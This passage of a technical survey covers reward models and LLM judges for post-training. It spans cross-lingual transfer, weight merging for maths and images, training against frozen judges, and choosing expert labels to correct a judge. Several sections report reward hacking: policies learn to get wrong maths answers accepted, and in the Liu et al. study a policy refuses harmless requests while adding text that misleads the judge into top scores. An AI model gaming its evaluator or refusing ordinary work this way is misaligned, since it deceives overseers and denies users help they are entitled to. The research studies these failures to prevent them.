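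Everyday chat in Chinese was a clear exception, where the English reward models scored 14.0 and 11.1 points lower than the Chinese ones. One of the English models scored only 54.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Despite their advantage over translated training data, English reward models can still work less well in other languages than in English. When Hong and colleagues tested finished models on the same benchmark, ArmoRM scored 90.4 in English, 80.1 in Spanish and 69.6 in Chinese. GPT-4o, used as a judge, scored 86.7 in English and 72.1 in Chinese.

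Despite these losses, the scores were good enough for training. The team had a Qwen policy write four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a preference pair. The team then trained the policy with DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from such pairs without a reinforcement-learning loop. Policies trained on the English reward model's choices did at least as well as those trained on the native model's choices in all four languages, tying in Chinese.

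### Limits of transfer between languages

Newer work is less encouraging about languages further from English. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), reward models trained on English preferences picked the preferred answer 57% to 68% of the time on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations of online questions and answers. The base model without preference training picked it 51% to 60% of the time, and on one Korean set the English training added nothing. *mR3* (2025) also describes existing reward models as weaker outside English. *Relic* (2025) warns of inaccurate reward signals in Indian languages with little training data and proposes adding a few worked examples to the reward model's input instead of retraining it.

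Translated benchmarks may also fail to reveal gaps in a reward model's cultural knowledge, because translating an English question doesn't make it a question about another culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduces a benchmark for cultural knowledge. An older Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters scored 72.6 on it, compared with 90.1 on a multilingual version of RewardBench. Wu and colleagues had expected a problem like this, since their method assumes that a good summary in one language is still good after translation.

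An English reward model can score answers in another language if they are first translated into English. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) describes this option. However, a fluent translation could hide clumsy grammar in the original, so a policy might get top scores for answers written in poor Turkish, for example.

Another option is to train on several languages at once. Wu and colleagues found that a reward model trained on German and English together was no better than one trained on English alone. But *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that multilingual training improved process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Across 11 languages, it beat training on one language, whether that was the policy's own or a foreign one.

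### Adding maths or code by averaging weights

A new domain poses a different problem from a new language, because the reward model may simply not know enough to tell a correct proof from a wrong one. Expert preference labels are expensive, but developers have already published many models fine-tuned for maths or programming. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, combined such a model with a general reward model. For each weight they computed

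merged weight = λ × (weight in the domain model) + (1 − λ) × (weight in the reward model),

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the domain model's share. They did this for all the transformer layers, which do most of the processing, and for the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token, or piece of text. If only one model had a token, they copied its embedding. The scoring head, the last layer that outputs the score, came unchanged from the reward model. They threw away the domain model's own output layer, which predicts the next word.

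Both models descend from the same pretrained model, so each weight equals a pretrained value plus a change from later training. The formula therefore amounts to

merged weight = pretrained weight + λ × (domain change) + (1 − λ) × (reward change).

Suppose a weight was 0.50 after pretraining, 0.60 in the maths model and 0.48 in the reward model. With λ = 0.35, the merged weight is 0.35 × 0.60 + 0.65 × 0.48 = 0.522. This combines about a third of the change from maths training with about two thirds of the change from reward training.

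Merging requires two models of the same architecture, because every weight needs a counterpart. In practice it also requires the same pretrained ancestor. In two networks that started from different random weights, the weights in the same position generally do unrelated jobs, and averaging them would destroy both. A developer with a Qwen reward model can't merge it with a Llama maths model in this way. (Averaging the weights of several reward models, which a later section covers, is subject to the same restriction.)

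Lin and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B. They trained the reward model on general preference data and also trained their own code model, but used two publicly available maths models, MetaMath and MAmmoTH. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on parts of RewardBench, and then the share of problems solved when it picked the best of 16 answers. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems and MBPP is a set of simple programming tasks.

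| Reward model (λ = 0.35) | Maths | Code | Hard chat | Safety | GSM8K, best-of-16 | MBPP, best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.2 | 78.9 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 35.3 | 17.2 |
| Merged with MetaMath | 79.6 | 85.7 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 40.7 | – |
| Merged with MAmmoTH | 85.2 | 84.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 40.5 | – |
| Merged with the code model | 71.8 | 84.3 | 45.6 | 43.9 | – | 17.2 |

Merging with the maths models helped with code as well. On MBPP the merged model was no better than the original, which the team attributes to the policy, because it wrote so few correct programs that the reward model rarely had one to pick. Scores on hard chat and safety, already below chance for the original reward model, fell slightly. Merging with a maths model and the code model together, at weights of 0.2 each, kept most of the gains in both domains.

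The same method raised the maths accuracy of a reward model built on Mistral 7B from 55.0 to 85.0, but best-of-16 on GSM8K improved only from 44.2 to 46.6. The benchmark used to measure the reward model's accuracy may exaggerate the gain, because its maths section pairs reference solutions with wrong solutions written by GPT-4, and a reward model can score well by recognising the style of the reference solutions.

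Accuracy depends heavily on the mixing weight λ. It fell when λ was large, probably because the scoring head had been trained on the output of the reward model's final layer and no longer matched the layers beneath it. Lin and colleagues recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5. Choosing within that range takes a small set of labelled pairs from the domain, so the method still needs some preference data. When they fine-tuned the reward model on such a set instead, RewardBench maths accuracy rose by only half a point, to 68.7.

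The experiments did not include training a policy with the merged model. Merging changed the score gaps between good and bad answers as well as the answers' ranking. On code, the average gap shrank steadily as λ grew. Narrower gaps weaken the reward relative to a KL penalty, so a developer would have to retune the penalty.

Maths models have also changed since 2024. Many are now trained by reinforcement learning with a verifier, while the models in *DogeRM* were trained on written solutions. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) compares the weight changes from the two kinds of training and finds that they differ in size by a factor of about 30. A mixing weight that suits one kind of maths model could therefore be useless for the other.

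### Do newer reward models need the help?

The Llama 2 reward model in *DogeRM* was weak at maths to begin with. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger one, the standard 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, without adapting it. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 competition maths problems, once with a verifier that checked the final answer and once with the reward model, which never saw a reference answer.

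| Test | Before training | Verifier | Reward model, maths prompts | Reward model, chat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| OlympiadBench (harder maths) | 38.7 | 41.3 | 38.8 | 43.6 |
| AIME (very hard maths) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 44.1 | 61.1 | 57.6 | 56.4 |

The reward model nearly matched the verifier on MATH500, but the verifier did better on AIME and on programming. Yin and colleagues conclude that most of the gain does not require explicitly checking correctness.

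This is hard to interpret because the policy in the last column, trained only on 5,000 open-ended chat prompts, improved just as much on MATH500. If almost any sensible training brings out the same ability in this base model, the result is weak evidence that Skywork-Reward-V2 can tell right maths from wrong. General reward models do have failures in maths, which a later section describes. Maths also wasn't really new to Skywork-Reward-V2, given how broad its training data was.

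The experiment adds to the evidence on mismatched base models from the previous section. The reward model is derived from Llama and the policy is a Qwen model, yet training went well. Training with a smaller, Qwen-based reward model from the same series gave about the same result on MATH500 but a lower win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark (53.5 against 61.2).

Specialised domains remain harder. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trained reward models mainly on criminal law from the Australian state of Victoria and tested them on American law. One model scored 16.2 points higher than its untuned version on questions about housing statutes, but only 4.3 points higher on bar exam questions. Even the larger gain may have little to do with law. The untuned model answered "Yes" to nearly every housing question, so it was right on all the questions where the answer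 was "Yes" but only 0.3% of those where it was "No". Training that only corrected this bias toward "Yes" would have raised its score.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that reward models that output a single score generalise especially badly. In one experiment it cites, replacing some words in the answers with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. The survey also notes that scores vary much more on unfamiliar material. In GRPO, this extra variation becomes noise in the advantages.

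### From text to images

After *DogeRM*, its four researchers tried merging across media. A text reward model can't process images, so it can't check whether a description of one is true. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about what is left on a tray, where the correct answer is two portions of fries. A text reward model scored that answer 0.57 and a wrong answer mentioning two hot dogs 1.21. Merging the model with a vision-language model changed the scores to 2.59 and 0.63.

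The vision-language model was Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which has an image encoder, a language model, and an adapter that feeds the encoded image into the language model. That language model and the study's two text reward models, Tulu 2.5 and Tulu 3, all descend from Llama 3.1 8B. Only the language-model part, which both kinds of model had, needed merging, and the merged model kept the encoder and adapter from the vision-language model and the scoring head from the reward model.

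The team compared the plain weighted average with three methods that work on changes from the pretrained model.

- Task arithmetic adds the two models' changes to the pretrained weights after multiplying both by the same factor λ. Unlike in an average, the shares needn't add up to 1, so both changes can enter at full strength.
- TIES keeps only the largest changes in each model. Where the two models changed a weight in opposite directions, it keeps the direction with the larger total and drops the other.
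- DARE deletes a random portion of the changes and scales up the rest to compensate. If it keeps 40%, it multiplies them by 2.5. It can precede either of the other two methods.

The team used two main tests. In VL-RewardBench, the scorer picks the better of two answers about an image, so guessing gets 50%. For TextVQA, the scorer picked one of eight answers to each question about text in a photograph.

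| Scorer | VL-RewardBench, Tulu 2.5 | TextVQA, Tulu 2.5 | VL-RewardBench, Tulu 3 | TextVQA, Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 48.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| Text reward model alone | 38.9 | 42.6 | 43.0 | 27.4 |
| Text reward model with a written description of the image | 43.8 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 38.3 |
| Weighted average | 51.0 | 54.7 | 51.5 | 45.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 57.9 | 59.0 | 63.7 | 36.0 |
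| TIES | 56.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 59.7 | 58.8 | 65.4 | 36.1 |
| DARE with TIES | 57.4 | 57.3 | 63.2 | 56.9 |

The vision-language model alone, prompted as a judge, scored 42.9 on VL-RewardBench and 46.4 on TextVQA, so merging produced a better model than either of the two it combined. The best merged model scored 66.0, about the same as GPT-4o's 65.8. The merged models did use the image, since removing it lowered the score of DARE with task arithmetic from 59.7 to 44.5. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test of reasoning about images, the merged models beat random choice by only a few points at best.

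The Tulu 3 results are a reason for caution about using such a model, because TIES gave the highest score on VL-RewardBench but one of the lowest on TextVQA, far below chance. Li and colleagues attribute this to the Tulu 3 reward model's weakness on TextVQA. They also used only 400 labelled examples to tune λ and the share of changes to keep. Accuracy on those examples ranged from 46.5% to 58.0%, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so many of these choices may have been close to arbitrary. As with *DogeRM*, nobody trained a policy against the merged models.

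*Learning What Matters* (2026) lists three 7-billion-parameter reward models trained on image preferences, which scored 73.0, 66.2 and 50.2 on VL-RewardBench. The best merged model scores about the same as the middle one. But reward models trained on image preferences can learn shortcuts from the text alone and then fail on new data where those shortcuts no longer hold, a problem that *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examines.

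Text preferences are useful for training image reward models too. *BaseReward* (2025) found that adding text-only pairs improved a multimodal reward model, but adding image pairs didn't improve performance on text. It suggests keeping two reward models and choosing between them by the type of input. *MSRL* (2026) trains a judge to reason about preferences, first on plentiful text data, then on image captions, and finally on the scarce pairs with real images. This takes far more compute than merging but doesn't require two compatible models.

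A newer alternative to merging needs nearly as little compute. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) left a Qwen3 vision-language model unchanged and trained only a scoring layer of a few thousand parameters on the output of one of its middle layers. The training pairs were web captions and altered versions of them, so preference labels were needed only to choose which layer to use. The 32-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench. Two scoring layers trained on different halves of the data tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at spotting descriptions of things that weren't in the image.

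## Using a general language model as the judge, unchanged

The judges used for the Skywork labels were about as accurate on benchmarks as the reward model trained on those labels, so one could skip the reward model and train a policy directly against an unchanged judge. Three recent projects did this, with very different results.

### Training on school maths against frozen judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GSM8K school maths problems, which can be graded without a judge because they all have known numerical answers. Wang hid these answers from the judge but could use them at any point in training to compare how many responses the judge accepted with how many were right.

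The policies were two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief training on 2,000 worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. Wang then trained them with GRPO on 5,473 other problems for 150 to 250 steps, using eight problems per step, eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. The judges were eight ready-made models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Wang tested 12 pairings of judge and policy, running each two to four times.

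The judge read a problem and a proposed solution and had to state in one word, yes or no, whether the final answer was correct. The reward came from the probabilities that the judge gave to the two words:

G = log( probability of "yes" / probability of "no" )

reward = σ(aG + b)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the reward lies between 0 and 1. For each judge, Wang fitted a and b on 4,000 answers that the policies had written before reinforcement learning. A reward of 0.8 then meant roughly an 80% chance that the answer was right. The fitting used the reference answers, so even the "unchanged" judges needed some labels.

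The adjustment was large for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, where the slope relating G to correctness was only about 0.11. When G is 10, the judge gives "yes" 22,000 times the probability of "no", but with that slope the odds that the answer is right are only three times as high as when G is 0. The judge was far too confident, although it ranked answers better than any other judge in the study. The adjustment corrects the confidence without changing which of two answers scores higher.

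To count accepted answers, Wang also set a threshold for each pairing at which the judge initially accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers. The table shows most of the pairings and two control runs in which the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The AUC measures the judge's quality before training. It is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

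| Judge | Policy | AUC | Acceptance, start → step 150 | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.61 → 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
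| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| Correct labels | 0.5B | – | – | 0.33 → 0.32 |
| Correct labels | 1.5B | – | – | 0.61 → 0.65 |

No judge clearly improved either policy. The best average gain at any point in training was 3.7 percentage points, about one standard error. With the weakest Qwen2.5 judge, the small policy ended up with every answer accepted but only 9% correct. The 7B judge did no harm, but the share of the larger policy's answers it accepted rose from 0.66 to 0.78 while the policy's accuracy stayed at 0.61.

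Training on correct labels shows how much of this the judges caused. In a more precise test on 500 problems, correct labels raised the larger policy's accuracy by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so improvement was possible, but training with the judges didn't achieve it. The small policy gained 0.022, which is within the noise, so its failure to improve may be due to the short training recipe and not to the judges. The recipe doesn't explain its collapse to 0.09, though, because with correct labels its accuracy stayed at 0.32.

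A developer without reference answers would have seen only the rising acceptance. Even the accuracy of the training answers would have been misleading, since it rose from 0.50 to 0.72 for the larger policy under the 7B judge. In training, the policy picks its words with some randomness, while the held-out test always takes the most probable word. Training mostly made the random answers more like the most probable ones, which were already right more often. Wang calls this sharpening and confirmed it in four pairings. With the 3B judge, for example, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.23 on random answers but by only 0.035 on the most probable ones, which is within the noise. Training on correct labels had the same early effect. Sharpening helps users who get random samples, but they could get most of the benefit by reducing the randomness.

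### A fluent solution with one wrong sum

The judges missed an addition error in one of the accepted answers. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge gave this solution a reward of 0.82.

The paper doesn't report the rewards of the other seven answers in that group. Suppose all seven were correct and got 0.80 each. GRPO would then give the wrong answer an advantage of +2.65 and each correct answer −0.38, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. The update would make the wrong answer more probable and the correct ones less probable.

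Groups in which every answer is wrong cause another problem. With correct labels they have no effect, but a judge rarely gives eight answers exactly the same score, so the update reinforces whichever wrong answer scored highest. Such groups must have been common for the small policy, which at first got only about one in five of its sampled answers right.

Most accepted wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. In a sample of 220, the first error was a wrong plan in 127 cases, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread number in 28. These answers contained no trick phrases, and in nearly all pairings they were shorter than the wrong answers the judge rejected. The policies wrote solutions like these before training, and the judges already accepted some of them, but training made such solutions more common. The 7B judge accepted 22% of the larger policy's wrong answers at the start and 54% late in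 training. For the 1.5B judge and the small policy, the share rose from 45% to 99%.

### Judge quality, or the gap between judge and policy?

Either the capability gap between judge and policy or the quality of the judge itself could explain how quickly and how far a policy learns to get wrong answers accepted. If the gap is the explanation, a judge is safe as long as it is far more capable than the policy. A better judge normally also means a wider gap, so Wang looked for pairings in which the two explanations lead to different predictions.

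The study defines the gap as

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) ).

The gap is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40 for the small policy and the 3B judge, and 1.49 for the larger policy and the 7B judge. If the gap protects the judge, the 3B judge should last at least as long as the 7B judge. Wang measured how long each judge took to accept half of the share of wrong answers that it had rejected at the start. The 3B judge took about 26 steps and the 7B judge about 90. By the end, the 3B judge accepted 82% of that share and the 7B judge 41%. A second comparison of this kind gave the same result.

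That is evidence against the gap as the main cause, but not proof that only the judge matters. Across all 12 pairings, the final level had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with the gap. The true correlation with the gap could easily be zero, but the difference between the two correlations could also be due to chance, and the pairings aren't independent because they share judges and policies.

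The study also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, where the gap should matter most. Wang cites a 2026 paper by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues that found reward hacking worsens in that situation. The only judge in Wang's study that was smaller than its policy, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 58.5% of the problems itself, about as many as the policy. It accepted nearly all wrong answers by the end, but so did the 1.5B judge with the same policy, so there was hardly any room for the smaller judge to do worse.

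The results are more useful for choosing a judge. Within each family the larger judge did better, but size did not predict performance well across families. The three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 37% (Qwen), 67% (Llama) and 85% (OLMo) of the wrong answers they had rejected at the start. AUC was a better predictor and correctly ranked three judges that Wang had held back for testing, though a random ranking would be right one time in six. Measuring AUC requires labelled answers from the developer's own policy, and the developer could also use these labels to try to correct the judge, as the next section describes.

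These results come from one task, one grading prompt and very small policies. Newer and larger judges may do better, and a later section describes a case where GPT-5 judges mixed tasks. The most important limitation is probably the one-word verdict, because a judge that has to answer immediately can't redo Randy's sum. If it could write out its working, it probably would have found the mistake. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, ran all the experiments and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the results.

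### Reasoning judges where no answer can be checked

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, as judges. The tasks were general requests without reference answers, including creative writing. The researchers used the open model gpt-oss-120b, instead of people, as their standard of quality. They trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with smaller Qwen3 models as judges, and checked whether the policies' answers also improved when judged by gpt-oss-120b.

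The judge scored each answer from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each. If the judge gave 7 and 8 a probability of 50% each, the reward would be 7.5. This distinguishes between answers more finely than whole numbers do.

With an unchanged Qwen3-4B as the reasoning judge, the rewards rose quickly, but the scores from gpt-oss-120b improved only a little. So this judge was not good enough, even with reasoning. Unchanged Qwen3 models also differed considerably from gpt-oss-120b before any training. Without reasoning, Qwen3-14B's agreement with gpt-oss-120b was 42, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. Criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt raised this to 61.

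Training the judges on about 164,000 of gpt-oss-120b's verdicts raised Qwen3-14B's agreement to 88. But every policy the team trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. The judge's scores approached the maximum of 9 while gpt-oss-120b's scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and neither the criteria nor a KL penalty at any of four strengths prevented it.

Reasoning judges that had also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning only appeared to solve the problem. Policies trained with them got increasingly high scores from gpt-oss-120b, especially after 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers read 100 answers from one of these policies, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and found that it had learned to refuse harmless requests and add text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. For example, when a user asked for a short essay on habits that lead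 to success, the policy wrote no essay, but gpt-oss-120b gave the answer 9 out of 9.

So gpt-oss-120b, the judge used as the standard, failed too. It was also unchanged, and much stronger than Qwen3-4B. The team rewrote its grading prompt several times to warn it about this kind of answer, without success. GPT-4.1 had the same weakness. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares answers, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1. Policies that started from the two Qwen models did not do as well there.

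The deception may have come from the imitation itself. A judge that copies gpt-oss-120b's reasoning probably also copies its blind spots, so a policy that exploits the copy can exploit the original. Two versions of the 4B reasoning judge fit this explanation, one trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and the other only on its scores. Policies trained with the first version did well with gpt-oss-120b, while those trained with the second fooled only the judge they were trained on. The two versions agreed with gpt-oss-120b at nearly the same rate (85.9 and 85.1), so checking agreement before training the policies would not have revealed the difference.

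Reasoning also means the judge needs a lot of compute. The most thorough 8B judge wrote nearly 1,000 tokens per verdict on average. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours in the longest runs. Training took about six times as long with judges that compared answers in pairs.

### Meta's comparison of trained and untrained judges

Another group at Meta got much better results from unchanged judges. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on 3,000 difficult maths problems. The judge reasoned about each solution without seeing a reference answer, then gave it 0 or 1. Unlike in the previous study, the researchers tested the policy on maths contests with known answers, so it could not raise its results by misleading a judge.

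The team compared reward models, unchanged judges and judges it trained beforehand. To train a judge, it sampled 16 solutions per problem, usually from the policy itself, and had gpt-oss-120b label them right or wrong. It then trained the judge with GRPO, rewarding it whenever its verdict matched the label. The table gives the policy's average score over five contests and, where the team reports it, its score on a set of physics problems.

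| Scorer used in training | Maths | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Athene-RM-8B, a reward model | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, a reward model | 36.0 | 16.9 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | 35.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unchanged | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, unchanged | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, unchanged | 41.9 | 16.5 |
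| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's answers | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers | 41.1 | – |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Qwen3-8B's answers | 40.4 | – |

The unchanged 32B judge produced a gain of 6.7 points, compared with 8.2 for the best trained judge. That 1.5-point difference overstates the benefit of training the judge, because most of it comes from one contest, HMMT 2024, where the score was 33.3 with the trained judge and 26.7 with the unchanged one. On the other four contests, the averages were 45.9 and 45.7. The trained judge was also 2.3 points better in physics. For maths, though, the unchanged judge was good enough, and using it avoids the need to label 18,774 answers and train a large model on 128 GPUs.

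Both judges trained on another model's answers improved on test answers from that model, but policies trained with them scored lower than those trained with the unchanged judge. Downloaded reward models have the same problem. A developer who can't train the judge on the current policy's answers may do better to use it unchanged.

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that training a judge is worthwhile only if the judge is much stronger than the policy, and Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, a summary for a wider audience, makes the same point. Training raised the 32B judge's accuracy on a balanced set of right and wrong answers from 70% to 81%. The 1.7B judge stayed at 57%, and the policy did slightly worse with the trained version of that judge than with the unchanged one. But this comparison cannot show whether the judge's lead over the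 policy matters or just its quality, because the 32B judge has both a larger lead and higher quality. Results with unchanged judges suggest that a lead in size, at least, is not enough. Llama-3.1-8B barely helped despite being nearly five times as large as the policy, while the policy improved by 3.6 points when it judged itself.

That last result is surprising for a judge with 57% accuracy. Sharpening may explain some of it, since the contest scores are averages over random samples, but probably not all of it. Training with the reward models should have sharpened the policy too, yet it improved the policy by less than a point or made it worse. The Skywork model had done much better in the earlier maths experiment by Yin and colleagues, but their policy was a base model with a lot of easy improvement left, whereas this one had already been trained extensively in reasoning.

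The team also trained the same policy on 1,000 open-ended chat prompts, with an unchanged Qwen3-1.7B as the judge. The judge compared answers in pairs, and each answer's reward was its average score over all its comparisons. Eight answers make 28 pairs, or 56 verdicts if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 43.9%, compared with 40.1% when the judge graded answers one at a time. Its win rate on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts rose from 6.9% to 14.7%.

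These chat results are weaker evidence than the maths results. GPT-4.1 graded Arena-Hard, and it was also the grader that the Llama policy's answers misled. Nothing suggests that this happened again, but a higher win rate with that judge does not rule it out. The team left training a judge for chat to future work, so there is no comparison with a trained judge.

### The same judges with a reference answer

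A judge can also act as a verifier, which receives the reference answer and decides only whether the policy's answer means the same thing. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, the larger Meta report that includes RLLM. They used problems whose answers are equations, matrices or sets, which can be written in many equivalent ways. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three verifiers and averaged its scores on eight tests.

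| Verifier | Simple answers in training | Complex answers in training |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify, a rule-based program | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier, a 1.5B model fine-tuned for the job | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, unchanged | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The policy scored 13.3 before training. When the training answers were mostly numbers, the choice of verifier made little difference. With complex answers, only the unchanged general model gave a large improvement, and the fine-tuned verifier left the policy below its starting score.

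Smaller general models were accurate too, so gpt-oss-120b's far larger size may not be the only reason it did better than the fine-tuned verifier. The researchers collected 168 cases in which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed, and had people decide whether the answers were equivalent. Unchanged Qwen3-4B agreed with their decisions 92% of the time, the same as a specialised verifier eight times its size. Unchanged gpt-oss-120b agreed 95% of the time, and general-verifier 83%.

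General-verifier reached 83% agreement on difficult cases, but about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong, compared with about one in 35 for gpt-oss-120b. Shang and colleagues' analysis links this type of error, a high score for a bad answer, to reward hacking. With general-verifier, the policy's score on the 2024 AIME contest fell from 12.5 to 0.4.

In the RLLM experiments, giving the unchanged 32B judge a reference answer raised its accuracy on the balanced test set from 70% to 87%. But the policy trained with reference answers averaged 41.2 on the maths contests, no better than the 41.9 of the policy trained without them.

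## Correcting an existing judge with a few expert labels

Unchanged judges often accepted more and more wrong answers as training went on, so a developer may want to have an expert check some of a judge's scores, then correct the judge before training. If the expert is a doctor or a lawyer, the budget may cover only a few answers, and the developer has to choose which ones. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing them called envelope sampling, which fits into a three-step protocol.

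1. The developer chooses n answers, and the expert scores them.
2. The developer uses these labels to recalibrate the judge, for example by rewriting its rubric.
3. The developer trains the policy against the recalibrated judge.

Developers often label answers that the policy wrote before training. These labels show how well the judge scores typical answers, but its worst errors may be on answers that the policy rarely writes. Training makes such answers common because the judge overrates them. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward model's uncertainty to decide when to call in a stronger judge. Asking the expert only about answers the judge is unsure of would miss errors that the judge makes confidently.

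### Which answers should the expert see?

The theory treats training as an idealised calculation. With a KL penalty, the best possible policy for a reward f gives each answer x a probability proportional to

(probability before training) × e^(κ f(x)),

where κ, the training pressure, is 1 divided by the KL coefficient β. At κ = 5, an answer that scores one point higher than another becomes about 148 times as probable relative to it.

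Let h be the expert's score and r the recalibrated judge's score. The regret is how much worse the policy trained on r is than a policy trained directly on h, measured by the expert's average score minus the KL penalty. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ (κ / 2) × coverage × variance of (h − r).

The variance is the label error, taken over the distribution from which the labelled answers come. A judge that scores every answer 0.2 too high has a variance of zero and does no harm, because only differences between scores affect the policy. Coverage is the largest ratio between an answer's probability after training and its probability of being drawn for labelling. If training raises an answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200 and the labelled answers come from the starting policy, coverage is at least 50. (Strictly, the bound takes the largest ratio over every policy between the one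 trained on r and the one trained on h.)

Nobody can calculate this coverage in advance, because it depends on the expert's scores for all answers. The researchers therefore assume that h and r are both close to the existing judge's scores. For each, the difference from the judge's scores has a standard deviation of at most M across the answers of the judge-trained policy (a policy trained against the unrepaired judge), and varies by at most S between any two answers. They can then calculate the highest probability that a policy trained on any permitted reward would give each answer. Scaling these probabilities to add up to 1 gives the envelope, the distribution with the lowest worst-case coverage.

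To sample from it, the developer first trains a policy against the unrepaired judge and has it write answers. If s is the probability of a complete answer under that policy, the developer keeps a rare answer with probability

1 / (1 − s + s × e^(κS)).

An answer nearly always passes if it is much rarer than e^(−κS) and usually fails if it is more common. The expert therefore sees answers that training against the judge encourages, with extra weight on the rarer ones. If hardly any answers pass, the developer can instead train a policy with a bonus for rare answers, but this has been shown only in small problems where every answer could be listed.

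### A worked example with 100 bad answers

The paper includes a simplified model in which the policy can give one good answer or any of K bad ones. If K = 100 and the bad answers equally share a total probability of 0.01, each has a probability of 0.0001 before training. The expert scores the good answer 0 and the bad ones −1. The judge also scores the good answer 0 but wrongly scores the bad ones, say, +1. An expert label replaces the judge's score for the labeled answer and leaves its other scores unchanged.

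The theorem assumes that the training pressure, κ, is high enough to expose the judge's errors. κ must be at least log 99, about 4.6, so the judge-trained policy gives a bad answer at least half the time. It must also be at least (log 200)/min(2M, S), where log 200 is about 5.3, so the extra weight is strong enough to reach every bad answer. With M = 1 and S = 2, the smallest values that always allow for this judge's errors, the second condition requires κ to be only 2.65 or more.

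For a failure probability of 0.05, the theorem gives these numbers of labels:

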